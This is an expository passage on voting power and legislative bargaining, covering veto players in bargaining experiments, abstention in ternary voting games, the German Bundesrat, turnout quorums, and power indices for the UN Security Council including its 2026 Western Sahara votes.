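A third explanation is that, given how the others behaved, refusing was more sensible than it is in the model. In the last four Nottingham games, players 2 and 3 earned 20.6 points each on average, so a player who refused an offer of 10 could reasonably hope to do better in the next round. Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman (2024), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty*, give a similar reason for departures from theory under majority rule. Their participants shared more equally than predicted and ran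 less risk of being excluded from later agreements, so waiting was less dangerous. This can explain why players refused offers of 10 or 15 points, but not why they so often refused 40.

The veto players could have refused poor offers for many rounds without losing any points, so their behaviour also needs explaining. Perhaps they disliked waiting. If they acted as though each refusal destroyed about 15% of the prize, the formula would give them 79 points on average, which is what they earned in the last four games. But it would also give them 102 points when they proposed and 67 when someone else did, whereas the actual figures within minimal winning coalitions were 83 and 79. Impatience fits the average but not the small difference between proposing and responding, so a shared view of what each role deserved seems more likely.

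### The core, the indices and the evidence

The core gives the veto player all 120 points, almost the same as the bargaining model does, and it is empty in the other two games. Veto players earned far less than either predicts. The Shapley–Shubik index is much closer to what players earned. In the last four Nottingham games, every average was within 2.3 points of the index. The veto player averaged 78.7 points, and the index assigns 80.

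The index was less successful in Ohio, where it would give the veto player two-thirds of the money, but the actual share was between 47% and 54%. The index cannot account for a cost of delay, or for whether players keep their roles between games or change them, as they did in Nottingham. Treating it as a general forecast of earnings based on one experiment would be risky.

The bargaining procedure also affects earnings. In an earlier experiment by Montero and colleagues (2008), anyone could make or amend a proposal at any time. Earnings were again close to the Shapley–Shubik index, and the veto player earned more than under Baron and Ferejohn's rules. One possible reason is that the two weaker players could underbid each other. The core's prediction depends on this competition, which the random choice of a single proposer prevents.

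Power indices and bargaining models can give opposite conclusions about a real council. When Greece joined the European Community in 1981, the old members kept their votes in the Council. Power indices imply that Luxembourg gained power. In the Baron–Ferejohn model, its share falls from 6.3% to 4%, while the shares of the six countries with the most votes before Greece joined rise slightly. No laboratory result can show which answer is right for the Council, because its governments do not draw lots for the right to propose.

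### A veto for everyone

Under unanimity, every member is a veto player, so no one has the advantage of being the only one. With three members, 120 points to divide and a 10% loss after each rejected proposal, a proposer has to give each colleague 36 points and keeps 48. Under majority rule, the proposer would give 36 points to only one colleague and keep 84.

Miller and Vanberg, in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, compared majority rule with unanimity in an experiment in which three players divided a sum that shrank each time they failed to agree. Unanimity produced more equal divisions, and everyone received something. It also caused more delay, partly because every player had to agree and partly because each player was more likely to refuse an offer.

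Delay can sometimes benefit the committee, however. Suppose the prize is 120 points today but will be 150 in the next and final round. Each of the three members then expects 50 points from waiting. Under majority rule, today's proposer can give one member 50 points for their vote and keep 70, so the committee agrees at once and loses the extra 30 points. Under unanimity, giving both other members 50 points would leave the proposer only 20, so the proposer prefers to wait. Agranov and colleagues tested bargaining over a prize whose future size was uncertain. Their results supported the prediction that majority rule, but not unanimity, can lead committees to agree too early.

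### When today's division becomes the next default

Baron and Ferejohn's game ends with the first agreement, but a law or a budget rule stays in force until the legislature replaces it, so each decision also determines what happens if the next proposal fails. Nunnari (2021), in *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power*, analyses such a committee, in which three players divide a new prize in every round. A proposal needs the votes of the veto player and one other member. If it fails, the previous round's division applies again.

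Suppose the current division of 120 points gives 60 to the veto player, 60 to player 2 and nothing to player 3. The veto player can offer player 3 a few of player 2's points and keep the rest. A short-sighted player 3 would accept any offer, but one who looks ahead asks for more, because player 3 can't later win any points that go to the veto player.

To find player 3's price, let a be the long-run value of each point that a weaker player holds in a division that gives the other weaker player nothing. Let b be the long-run value to the excluded player of each point that the other one holds. If the division stays as it is, the excluded player gets nothing now. In the next round, there is a one-third chance that the excluded player proposes and takes over those points, worth a each. Otherwise, the other weaker player keeps the division in place, or the veto player makes an offer that is just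 acceptable, and either is worth b. Future rounds count for a fraction δ of the present one, so

b = δ(a + 2b)/3, which gives b/a = δ / (3 − 2δ).

The veto player therefore has to offer player 3 the fraction δ/(3 − 2δ) of player 2's points. With δ = ½ this is a quarter, so player 3 gets 15 points and the veto player's share rises from 60 to 105. With δ = ¾ it is a half, and the veto player's share rises only to 90. The next time the veto player proposes, it offers player 2 the same fraction of player 3's points and keeps the rest. When one of the other two proposes, it leaves the veto player's share unchanged and takes the rest. The veto player's share therefore never falls once one of the others has nothing, and it approaches the whole prize, more slowly if the players are patient.

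A veto player may even accept a temporary loss. Suppose the current division is 50 for the veto player, 50 for player 2 and 20 for player 3, with δ = ¾. Player 2 can propose 80 for itself, 40 for the veto player and nothing for player 3, and the veto player will agree. It gives up ten points now, but the next time it proposes, it will need 40 points instead of 55 to win player 3's vote.

Equilibria in which the weaker players keep something also exist when δ is above 0.68. Nunnari excludes them by requiring that small changes in the current division have only small effects on players' expected payoffs, and that proposers choose consistently among their options. Below δ = 0.6 he needs neither condition, because the only division that can be permanent in any equilibrium is the one that gives the veto player everything. In a related model by Diermeier and colleagues (2017), patient players divide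 objects that cannot be split, and the stable divisions are those that treat the two weaker players equally. Each weaker player refuses to help the veto player take the other's share because it expects to lose its own share next.

Nunnari tested his model with 96 students in San Diego. After each round, a die roll determined whether the same committee would continue, with probability ½ in some sessions and ¾ in others. The veto player's average share rose from round to round, and it rose faster when the probability was ½. When a committee had given the veto player at least two-thirds of the prize, the next decision kept the share at that level 97% to 98% of the time.

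The results departed from his prediction mainly in divisions that gave each player at least a quarter. He predicted that none of these would survive the next vote, but 55% did when the probability of continuing was ½, and 80% did when it was ¾. At ¾, other equilibria can protect the weaker players, and the divisions survived more often when players were more patient, as mutual defence would require. The 55% is harder to explain this way, because no equilibrium makes such divisions last at ½.

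The veto player's advantage in these models also depends on being able to propose. If only the other two members can propose, Nunnari's veto player keeps its initial share but never adds to it. In the 20-round veto game, where the default is nothing, such a player would get nothing. The last proposer would keep all 120 points, so the veto player would have nothing to gain by waiting and would accept zero in every earlier round. Sung, in his *Dissertation abstract* (2007), suggests limiting veto players' right to propose, for example by restricting their ability to chair committees.

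## Abstention as a third vote, 1997 onward

In the bargaining experiments, every member had to accept or refuse each proposal. Power indices and most other theory since 1944 also allow only a yes or a no. But members of most parliaments and councils can also abstain, and an abstention often has a different effect from a no. *Ternary Voting Games* (Machover and Felsenthal, 1997) therefore models abstention as a third choice.

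### Misreported rules

Felsenthal and Machover found that researchers had described real voting rules incorrectly, in addition to simplifying their models by leaving out abstention. Their main examples in *Models and reality* (2002) are the US legislature and the UN Security Council, which nearly everyone who wrote about voting power had described as though abstaining were the same as voting no.

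Counting absent members as opponents can greatly overstate the number of votes a bill needs. The US House of Representatives has 435 members, and 218 must be present for a valid vote. An ordinary bill passes if more members vote yes than no, so if only 218 take part, 110 yes votes are enough. If the absent members counted as opponents, the bill would need 218.

Felsenthal and Machover suspected "theory-laden observation", in which people who have learned a theory see what it leads them to expect. To test this, they checked introductory textbooks on American government and international relations, whose authors had no yes-or-no model to fit. If the theory alone had caused the errors, the textbooks should have been right. But in *Misreporting rules*, Felsenthal and Machover (2001) found the same mistakes there, and the test was inconclusive. They also considered another explanation, that abstention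 in these two bodies is too rare and unimportant for anyone to notice.

Some theorists had deliberately left out abstention because they thought it irrational. Machover finds this strange, since social choice theory has always allowed rational voters to be indifferent. He cites the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who thought members had a duty to attend and vote but wanted a third list for "neuters" beside the ayes and noes. Bentham argued that requiring undecided members to answer yes or no forces them to lie. A declared abstention is also open to public criticism, whereas an absent member can make excuses. Many neutral votes would also show an assembly that it needed more debate.

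Freixas and Palacios (2008) mention two earlier exceptions in *Probabilistic power indices for games with abstention*. Peter Fishburn discussed abstention for a few pages in a 1973 book but considered only a special class of weighted games. Ariel Rubinstein, in a 1980 article, allowed voters more than two options but did not rank those options from least to most support.

### What an abstention does

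Suppose two members of a five-member committee vote yes, one votes no and two abstain. The result depends on what the rule compares the yes votes with.

| The proposal passes if | Effect of abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|
| more than half of all members vote yes | same as a no | fails, 2 of 5 |
| more than half of those present vote yes | same as a no, unless the abstainer leaves the room | fails, 2 of 5; passes, 2 of 3, if both abstainers leave |
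| more members vote yes than no | drops out | passes, 2 to 1 |
| yes votes and abstentions together outnumber the noes | same as a yes | passes, 4 to 1 |

People call both the first and third rules "simple majority". The yes-or-no model describes a rule exactly if abstaining has the same effect as voting no, as under the first rule, which is the simple game [3; 1,1,1,1,1]. The model fails when abstaining has a different effect from voting either yes or no, as it does under the third rule and for permanent members of the Security Council.

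The last rule is unusual, but *Abstentions in the German Bundesrat and ternary decision rules* (Birkmeier, Käufl and Pukelsheim, 2011) gives an example. In 1802 Swiss voters cast more votes against a new constitution than for it, but the authorities counted the people who had not voted as supporters, and the constitution took effect.

Some bodies count abstentions differently for different kinds of decisions. In the EU Council, an abstention usually has the same effect as a no vote, but it does not block a decision that requires unanimity.

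Machover also distinguishes active abstention, in which a voter declares "I abstain", from abstention by default, in which the voter does not turn up or leaves before the vote. Most rules count the two the same way, but the difference matters under the second rule in the table and whenever a vote requires a minimum attendance.

### The German Bundesrat

The Bundesrat, where Germany's 16 state governments vote on federal laws, requires a fixed number of yes votes. Four states have six votes each, one has five, seven have four and four have three, which makes 69. An ordinary decision needs 35 votes and a constitutional amendment 46. The Bundesrat's *Plenary Session Voting* explains that a neutral position is impossible in principle, because an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The chamber's president usually counts only the votes in favour.

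States still abstain because each must cast all its votes the same way, and most have coalition governments, often of parties that oppose each other in federal politics. Coalition partners commonly agree in advance to abstain whenever they disagree on a federal issue. This protects the state government from a quarrel over a matter it does not control, but it makes bills harder to pass. For example, a motion with 34 votes in favour, 10 against and 25 abstentions fails.

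An abstention in the Bundesrat counts against the motion. It therefore hurts a law when the Bundesrat is voting on whether to approve it, and helps the law when the vote is on whether to object.

Wolfgang Schäuble, the interior minister from 2005 to 2009, proposed leaving abstentions out of the count, so that a motion would need a majority or two-thirds of the votes cast. To see what this would change, Birkmeier and colleagues assumed that each state abstains with the same probability t and otherwise votes yes or no with equal probability. Their model gives these chances that a motion passes:

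| Chance that a state abstains | Majority, present rule | Majority of votes cast | Two-thirds, present rule | Two-thirds of votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 11% | 11% |
| 1/10 | 35% | 49% | 5% | 12% |
| 1/3 | 9% | 49% | under 1% | 16% |

If the Bundesrat left abstentions out of the count, a two-thirds majority would become slightly easier to reach as more states abstained. With fewer states voting, lopsided results are more common, just as four coin tosses are more likely than forty to give at least three-quarters heads. Birkmeier and colleagues doubt that frequent abstention should make it easier to amend the constitution, and suggest that the Bundesrat could leave out abstentions in ordinary votes only. The choice of rule hardly changes the states' relative power.

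The model exaggerates how independent the states are. States with coalitions of the same kind are likely to abstain on the same bills, so the chance of failure would be much higher for controversial bills than for others. Birkmeier and colleagues also use a common probability for the states, which they call a bold assumption, because they could not get enough data to estimate separate ones.

The rule is still in force. The constitution requires a majority of all 69 votes, so changing the rule would take a constitutional amendment. The amendment would need 46 votes in the Bundesrat, and abstentions would count against it too.

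### Ternary voting games

A ternary voting game is a rule that turns every possible combination of yes votes, abstentions and no votes into a pass or a failure. In the definition that Machover and Felsenthal introduced, it must meet three conditions:

- If everyone votes yes, the proposal passes.
- If everyone votes no, it fails.
- If a voter moves from no to abstention, or from abstention to yes, a proposal that was passing still passes.

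Birkmeier and colleagues also require a proposal with no yes votes to fail. The original definition allows a proposal to pass when everyone abstains, which they consider impractical.

Three voters can vote in 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways. Suppose that a proposal passes if it gets more yes votes than no votes. It then passes in 10 cases:

| Yes | No | Abstentions | Number of ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
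| 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

By symmetry, the noes are ahead in another 10 cases. The remaining seven are ties, which also defeat the proposal. If all 27 cases are equally likely, the proposal passes 37% of the time, compared with 50% when nobody can abstain.

A voter is decisive if the proposal would pass with their yes vote and fail with their no vote. The other two voters can vote in nine ways, and whether the first is decisive depends on the others' lead, the number of yes votes minus no votes.

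- If the lead is 0, which happens in three ways, the proposal passes only if the third voter votes yes.
- If the lead is 1, which happens in two ways, the proposal passes unless the third voter votes no.
- With any other lead, the third voter makes no difference.

The voter is therefore decisive in five of nine cases, compared with two of four when nobody can abstain. The result changes when the voter moves from abstention to yes in three of these cases, and from no to abstention in the other two.

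When everyone can abstain, a voter who takes a side is also slightly more likely to get the result they want, with a probability of 7/9 compared with 3/4 without abstention. Only opponents gain, because ties defeat the proposal. A yes voter gets the preferred result in six of nine cases and a no voter in eight.

Machover and Felsenthal also asked which rule gives voters the most total influence. In the example, the three voters' probabilities of being decisive add up to 5/3 with abstention and 3/2 without. No ternary rule for three voters gives a higher total than majority of votes cast. Birkmeier and colleagues proved that this holds for any number of voters, provided all are equally likely to abstain.

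The proof compares each voter's chances of winning and losing. A decisive voter who takes a side always wins. A voter who takes a side without being decisive is equally likely to win or lose, since yes and no votes are equally likely. The chance that a voter wins minus the chance that they lose is therefore (1 − t) times their probability of being decisive. Summed over all voters, this difference is (1 − t) times their total influence. The sum is also the average number by which winners outnumber losers, which is greatest when the larger side always wins.

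### More levels of support and more outcomes

Josep Freixas and William Zwicker generalised these games in 2003 to (j,k) games, in which each voter chooses one of j ordered levels of support and the group reaches one of k ordered outcomes. More support from a voter never lowers the outcome. An ordinary simple game is a (2,2) game, and a ternary voting game is a (3,2) game.

When voters can abstain, each voter can have one weight for a yes and another for a no. If abstention counts as zero, the no weight is negative or zero. For example, a rule that requires two-thirds of the votes cast gives each yes a weight of 1 and each no a weight of −2, because each no cancels two yeses. The proposal passes if the total is at least zero and at least one voter votes yes.

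The extra choice makes counting harder, since ten voters can vote in 59,049 ways instead of 1,024. For weighted games, Freixas and Palacios extend the generating functions that Brams and Affuso used. Each of the other voters contributes a factor with three terms, for a yes, an abstention and a no. With two other voters and majority of votes cast, the product is

(x + 1 + x⁻¹)² = x² + 2x + 3 + 2x⁻¹ + x⁻².

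Each exponent is a possible lead, and its coefficient is the number of ways to reach that lead. The third voter is decisive at leads of 0 and 1, which have coefficients 3 and 2, respectively.

The Shapley–Shubik index also extends to these games. In *Axiomatizations for the Shapley-Shubik power index*, Kurz, Moyouwou and Touyem (2020) suppose that voters announce their choices in a random order, with every level equally likely. For each outcome above the lowest, the pivot is the voter whose announcement settles whether the group will reach at least that outcome. A voter's index is their probability of being the pivot, averaged over these outcomes.

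Their (3,3) example could describe two referees who each recommend that a journal reject, revise or accept an article. The journal accepts the article if either referee recommends acceptance. Otherwise, it asks for a revision if referee 2 recommends one, and rejects the article if not. The referees have equal power over acceptance, so each is pivotal half the time. Referee 2 has more power over whether the article avoids rejection, and is pivotal two-thirds of the time. The indices are therefore 5/12 for referee 1 and 7/12 for referee 2.

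As the number of levels grows, the games approach decisions about a number, such as a tax rate. *Measuring Voting Power in Convex Policy Spaces* (2013) develops power indices for this case, in which voters and the group can choose any value between 0 and 1.

### Power to pass and power to stop

Freixas and Lucchetti (2014), in *Power in voting rules with abstention*, propose measuring a voter's influence with two numbers instead of one. The first is the probability that switching between abstention and yes changes the result, and the second is the same probability for switching between no and abstention. The two add up to the voter's probability of being decisive.

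In one example, a proposal passes if a or b votes yes and c does not vote no. Voter a is decisive in four of the nine combinations of the other two votes, when b does not vote yes and c does not vote no. In all four, the proposal passes if a votes yes and fails if a abstains or votes no. Voter c is decisive in five of nine, when a or b votes yes, and in all five c can block the proposal only by voting no. A single measure of decisiveness ranks c slightly above a. Measuring the effect of yes over abstention separately from that of no over abstention also shows that a's yes can pass a proposal but a's no adds nothing to an abstention, while c can only stop proposals.

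This difference changes the relationship between Coleman's two measures of a member's power. In an ordinary simple game, his power to prevent action and his power to initiate it are proportional, so they rank the members in the same way and give them the same shares. Freixas and Palacios show that this is no longer true with abstention. In their example, a proposal passes in any of three cases:

- Voters 1 and 2 both vote yes.
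- Voter 1 votes yes and neither of the others votes no.
- Voters 2 and 3 vote yes and voter 1 does not vote no.

Only six of the 27 ways of voting meet at least one of these conditions. The measures are:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases where yes instead of abstention decides | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Cases where no instead of abstention decides | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Probability of being decisive | 5/9 | 4/9 | 2/9 |
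| Power to prevent action | 6/6 | 6/6 | 3/6 |
| Power to initiate action | 9/21 | 6/21 | 3/21 |

The indices still give sensible results. Voters 1 and 2 can each defeat any proposal by voting no, so each scores 1 on the power to prevent action. Voter 1's yes is enough to pass a proposal more often than voter 2's, so voter 1's power to initiate action is 1.5 times voter 2's.

Without abstention, each case in which a voter is decisive includes one winning vote and one losing vote. Both of Coleman's measures therefore count each case once and differ only in their denominators.

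With abstention, the voter has three possible votes in each case. If the proposal needs the voter's yes to pass, one of these votes wins and two lose. If the voter only has to avoid saying no, two win and one loses. The power to prevent action counts winning votes that the voter could turn into losing ones, so cases of the second kind count twice. Voter 1 has four cases of the first kind and one of the second, which gives 4 + 2 × 1 = 6. The power to initiate action counts losing votes that the voter could turn into winning ones, so cases of the first kind count twice, which gives 2 × 4 + 1 = 9.

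The two measures remain proportional only if the ratio between the two kinds of case is the same for every voter. Voter 1's ratio is four to one, while the others have equal numbers of each.

### Deciding first whether to vote

Matthew Braham and Frank Steffen objected in 2002 that many abstainers do not choose a middle position between yes and no. They argued that when a rule counts only the votes cast, a voter first decides whether to take part and then how to vote. Their model is therefore a collection of ordinary simple games, one for each possible set of participants. Three voters can form eight such sets, including the empty one.

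In the three-voter example, someone who takes part alone decides the result. With one other participant or two, their chance of being decisive is 1/2. If each of the others stays away with probability 1/3, the participant is alone with probability 1/9, so the overall chance is

1/9 × 1 + 8/9 × 1/2 = 5/9.

The ternary game gives the same answer because, as Lindner (2008) shows in *A Special Case of Penrose's Limit Theorem When Abstention Is Allowed*, each combination of votes has the same probability in both models if the probability t of abstaining is the same. For example, any given assignment of one yes, one no and one abstention to three voters has probability t × ((1 − t)/2)², whichever decision comes first.

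Braham and Steffen, however, gave no power to a voter who stays away, so the average power in the example is only 2/3 × 5/9 = 10/27. Lindner calls this view controversial and does not adopt it. If the other two voters have split one to one, an absent voter could have passed the proposal by turning up. Whether to count this case depends on whether the measure covers what a voter could do or only what the voter actually did.

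The two models also suggest different values for t. Felsenthal and Machover gave yes, no and abstention a probability of 1/3 each, on the principle that options are equally likely if nothing is known about them. If a voter first decides whether to vote and then how, the same principle gives abstention a probability of 1/2, and yes and no 1/4 each.

Machover concedes that there is no good justification for setting the probability of abstention at either 1/3 or 1/2. Yes and no votes are symmetric, which is a reason to treat them as equally likely, but abstention is not symmetric with either. He considers 1/3 unrealistically high and 1/2 perhaps even less realistic. Birkmeier and colleagues regard 1/3 as close to the highest value likely in practice.

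The assumed probability that a voter abstains, t, matters a great deal in small committees. With three voters and a majority of votes cast needed to pass a motion, a voter is decisive with probability (1 + t²)/2.

| Probability of abstaining | Voter is decisive | Proposal passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1/10 | 50.5% | 43.9% |
| 1/3 | 55.6% | 37.0% |
| 1/2 | 62.5% | 34.4% |

At an abstention rate of 10%, abstention adds only half a percentage point to a voter's chance of being decisive. The rise from two in four to five in nine therefore depends mostly on the assumption that a third of voters abstain. The chance of passing is more sensitive to abstention, because with three voters even a few abstentions make ties much more common.

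In large bodies, t has little effect on relative power. Lindner proves that when decisions require a majority of votes cast, and the weights meet some conditions, the ratio of two voters' power approaches the ratio of their weights as the number of voters grows. This holds for any t between 0 and 1. Lindner also treats each state in the US Electoral College as one voter that may abstain. California, with 55 of the 538 electoral votes after the 2000 census, has 10.2% of the weight. Its share of power is 11.4% without abstention, 11.0% if t is 1/3 and 10.7% if t is 1/2.

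California's own probability of being decisive, however, rises from 57% to 64% when t goes from 1/3 to 1/2. Researchers can therefore choose t fairly freely when comparing members of a large body, but they need to estimate t to find out how often a member decides the result. Felsenthal and Machover proposed a version of their measure that allows any value of t, including one based on voting records.

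### Turnout quorums

Some referendums are valid only if enough people vote. Suppose 100 people can vote and at least 50 must take part. If 45 vote yes and 10 vote no, turnout is 55 and the proposal passes. If the 10 opponents stay at home, turnout is 45 and the proposal fails, even though everyone who voted supported it.

The third condition for a ternary voting game requires that support for a proposal rise or stay the same when an opponent switches from no to abstention. A turnout requirement of this kind breaks that condition, because the switch can defeat the proposal by lowering turnout. Lindner points out that the model therefore excludes referendums with such a requirement, like Italy's.

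A boycott can succeed only if the supporters cannot reach the quorum of 50 alone. With 50 supporters, the proposal would pass whatever the opponents did. With 45, at least six of the ten opponents must stay at home, since five no votes would bring turnout to 50. The opponents therefore need to act together, because if only six plan to stay at home and one of them votes no instead, the proposal passes.

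Opponents of a proposal can check whether people keep to a boycott more easily than whether they keep a promise to vote no, because polling stations record who has voted but not how. A boycott also weakens the secrecy of the ballot, because if opponents are expected to stay at home, anyone seen voting looks like a supporter.

In June 2025 Italians voted on five proposals, four about employment law and one to shorten the residence required for citizenship. Each needed a turnout of more than half the electorate. A majority of voters supported each proposal, but turnout was only about 30%, so all five failed. Parties in the governing coalition had encouraged people not to vote. The prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, went to a polling station but did not take the ballot papers, so she did not count towards the turnout.

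The proposals legally failed for lack of a quorum, but this does not show that they would have passed without a boycott. The non-voters included both deliberate opponents and people who had no interest in the questions. Even the most popular proposals had the support of little more than a quarter of the electorate, so a large turnout of opponents could also have defeated them.

In legislatures with a quorum, a member who is present and abstains usually counts towards it, while an absent member does not. An accurate model must therefore include four choices: voting yes, voting no, abstaining while present, and staying away. If too few members attend, the legislature usually cannot vote, and the proposal may come back later. Lindner suggests treating this deferral as a third outcome, alongside passage and rejection.

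A quorum that counts only yes votes avoids the incentive to boycott. Suppose a proposal needs more yes votes than no votes, and yes votes from at least 25 of the 100 people entitled to vote. With 45 in favour and 10 against, it passes whether or not the opponents turn up. Under this rule, an opponent never does better by staying at home than by voting no.

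## The UN Security Council: veto and abstention together, 1946 to 2026

The UN Security Council has 15 members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and the UN General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. An elected member's abstention has the same effect as a no vote, but a permanent member's does not, so the Council is partly a simple game and partly a ternary voting game.

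### The text and the practice

Under Article 27(3) of the UN Charter, decisions on anything other than procedure need "an affirmative vote of nine members including the concurring votes of the permanent members". Read literally, this means all five permanent members must vote yes, so an abstention by any of them blocks the resolution.

The same paragraph makes an exception for votes on the peaceful settlement of a dispute, in which any member that is a party to the dispute must abstain. This exception fits badly with the literal reading, because if every abstention by a permanent member blocked, the duty to abstain would give a permanent member an automatic veto over its own disputes.

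The Council has not followed the literal reading since 1946. Since then, according to *Voting Power in the UN Security Council* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2014), a permanent member that declares "I abstain" has not blocked a resolution. The same has applied since 1947 to a permanent member that takes no part in the vote, and since 1950 to one that is absent. No legally binding authority ever established this practice, which may explain why the text still requires concurring votes. UN members did amend the article in 1965, but only to raise the number of votes required from seven to nine when the Council grew from 11 members to 15.

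### The rule as written

Taken literally, Article 27(3) is a weighted voting game with a quota of 39, in which each permanent member has a weight of 7 and each elected member a weight of 1. If a permanent member's weight is x, the quota must be at most 5x + 4, so that the five permanent members and four elected ones win, and more than 4x + 10, so that four permanent members and all ten elected ones lose. Both conditions can hold only if x is more than 6, and 7 is the smallest whole number that works.

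A winning coalition consists of all five permanent members and at least four of the ten elected ones. The elected members can form 1,024 possible sets, of which 1 + 10 + 45 + 120 = 176 have fewer than four members. That leaves 848 winning coalitions out of 32,768 possible coalitions, so the Council's power to act is 2.6%.

A permanent member is critical in all 848 winning coalitions. An elected member is critical only if exactly three of the other nine elected members are also in favour, which can happen in 84 ways. The total is 5 × 848 + 10 × 84 = 5,080 swings. The Banzhaf index is therefore 848/5,080 = 0.167 for a permanent member and 84/5,080 = 0.0165 for an elected one.

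### The rule as practised

If permanent members can also abstain, each has three choices, while each elected member still has two that differ in effect. The members can then vote in 3⁵ × 2¹⁰ = 248,832 ways.

For a resolution to pass, no permanent member may vote no. Each of the five then has two choices left, yes or abstention, and each elected member has yes or no. The resolution passes if at least nine of the 15 choose yes. The number of ways to pick nine or more members out of 15 is

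5,005 + 3,003 + 1,365 + 455 + 105 + 15 + 1 = 9,949.

The Council's power to act is 9,949/248,832, or 4.0%. Coleman's 1971 figure was wrong, Felsenthal and Machover made another error in 2001, and their 2014 paper corrects both.

On procedural questions any nine votes are enough and nobody has a veto. The same 9,949 groups win, but there are only 32,768 ways of voting, so a procedural motion passes in 30% of them. On substantive questions, the five vetoes reduce that share to 4%.

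An elected member is decisive if no permanent member votes no and exactly eight of the other 14 members vote yes, which can happen in 3,003 ways. A permanent member can be decisive in two situations, provided none of the other four votes no. If exactly eight others vote yes, the resolution needs this member's yes as the ninth vote, which gives 3,003 cases. If nine or more others vote yes, the resolution passes unless this member votes no, which adds 3,473 cases for a total of 6,476.

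| | As written | As practised |
|---|---|---|
| Ways of voting that pass a resolution | 848 of 32,768 | 9,949 of 248,832 |
| Council's power to act | 2.6% | 4.0% |
| Banzhaf index, permanent member | 0.167 | 0.104 |
| Banzhaf index, elected member | 0.0165 | 0.048 |
| Penrose measure, permanent member | 0.052 | 0.078 |
| Penrose measure, elected member | 0.005 | 0.024 |
| Elected member's power to prevent action | 9.9% | 30.2% |

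Elected members gain most from the practice of not counting a permanent member's abstention as a veto. When permanent members abstain, supporters need more of their nine votes from elected members. An elected member's power to prevent action, as measured by Coleman's index, triples under this practice, while a permanent member's stays at 100%.

Weights can also express the practice if a no vote has its own weight. A yes counts 1, an abstention counts 0, a no from an elected member counts 0, and a no from a permanent member counts −6. A resolution passes if the total is at least nine. With 14 votes in favour and one veto, the total is only eight.

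### How much stronger is a permanent member?

Under the rule as practised, the Banzhaf indices make a permanent member about 2.2 times as powerful as an elected one, while the Penrose measures make it 3.2 times as powerful. In an ordinary simple game these ratios would be the same. Here they differ because Felsenthal and Machover's index uses the raw numbers of decisive cases, 6,476 and 3,003, while the Penrose measure divides each number by the number of ways the other 14 members can vote. There are 82,944 such ways for a permanent member and 124,416 for an elected one, because five of an elected member's colleagues have three choices, compared with four of a permanent member's. Rescaling the Penrose measures to add up to one gives 0.124 for a permanent member and 0.038 for an elected one, which keeps the ratio at 3.2.

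Both ratios also assume that a permanent member votes yes, votes no and abstains equally often, which Felsenthal and Machover call debatable. Suppose instead that it abstains with some other probability and otherwise votes yes or no with equal probability. The Penrose measures then change as follows:

| Chance that a permanent member abstains | Resolution passes | Permanent member | Elected member | Ratio |
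|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6% | 0.052 | 0.005 | 10.1 |
| 1/10 | 3.2% | 0.062 | 0.011 | 5.8 |
| 1/3 | 4.0% | 0.078 | 0.024 | 3.2 |
| 1/2 | 4.0% | 0.083 | 0.031 | 2.7 |

If permanent members abstain only one time in ten, the ratio is nearly twice as high as Felsenthal and Machover's. Any estimate of the Council's inequality therefore depends on how often its permanent members abstain.

The choice of index matters even more. *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games* (Abe, 2026) compares three indices for the rule as written. A permanent member has about 100 times the power of an elected member on the Shapley–Shubik index, 10 times on the Banzhaf index and 2.5 times on an index that John Deegan and Edward Packel proposed in 1978.

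The Shapley–Shubik ratio is so high because an elected member is the pivot only if all five permanent members and exactly three elected ones have joined before it. The chance of this is 84/45,045, or about one in 536. The Deegan–Packel index assumes that only minimal winning coalitions form, that all are equally likely, and that their members share equally. Every minimal winning coalition here has nine members, the five permanent ones and four of the ten elected ones. A permanent member therefore belongs to all of these coalitions and an elected member to 40% of them, so the ratio is 2.5 to 1.

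None of these ratios accounts for the time countries spend off the Council. The UN has 193 members, so 188 countries share ten elected seats, and each sits on the Council about 5% of the time on average. Multiplying an elected member's Penrose measure by that fraction raises the ratio of a permanent member's measure to an elected member's from 3.2 to about 61. At least on this measure, permanence adds far more to the value of a permanent seat than the veto does.

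### Western Sahara, 30 October 2026

On 30 October 2026 the Council voted on two drafts about its mission in Western Sahara, a former Spanish colony that Morocco annexed. The mission had monitored a ceasefire since 1991 and was supposed to help prepare a referendum on the territory's future. *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* (Lederer, 2026) describes a US draft that supported Moroccan sovereignty and would have closed the mission in April 2027, and a Russian draft that would have extended the mission's mandate for a year.

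The US draft received 11 votes in favour, two more than it needed, but failed because Russia voted no. The Chinese news report *俄美互投反对票 安理会未能延长西撒特派团任期* (尚, 2026) lists China, Pakistan and Somalia as the three abstainers. Russia was the only decisive member, since the draft would have passed if Russia had abstained, and no supporter could have saved it by voting differently.

A year earlier, on 31 October 2025, the Council extended the mission with 11 votes in favour, according to the United Nations (2025). China, Pakistan and Russia abstained, and Algeria did not take part in the vote. That resolution treated Morocco's plan for an autonomous Western Sahara as a basis for negotiation, whereas the 2026 draft described autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty as the only feasible solution. The 2026 draft also received 11 votes in favour, but it failed because Russia voted against it instead of abstaining.

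The Russian draft then received three votes in favour, one against and 11 abstentions. The United States voted no, but its veto was not needed because the draft was six votes short. The abstentions did not change the outcome, since the American vote would have defeated the draft even if all 11 abstainers had voted yes. Under a rule requiring only a majority of votes cast, the US draft would have passed by 11 to 1 and the Russian one by 3 to 1.

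The mission's mandate expired the next day. Because the mission would end by default if neither draft passed, the deadlock closed it sooner than either side had proposed. Both drafts would have kept it going for at least another six months.

### Resolutions that pass without all five

China and Russia often abstain on resolutions that they dislike but do not want to block. In 2026 the Council renewed its sanctions on South Sudan with exactly nine votes in favour and six abstentions, from China, Russia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Liberia, Pakistan and Somalia (United Nations, 2026).

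This vote shows two ways a member can be decisive. Each of the nine supporters could have defeated the resolution by abstaining, so Denmark, Panama or Latvia could have stopped it, just as the United States could. China and Russia abstained, but either could have defeated it by voting no. Only the other four abstainers could not have changed the result.

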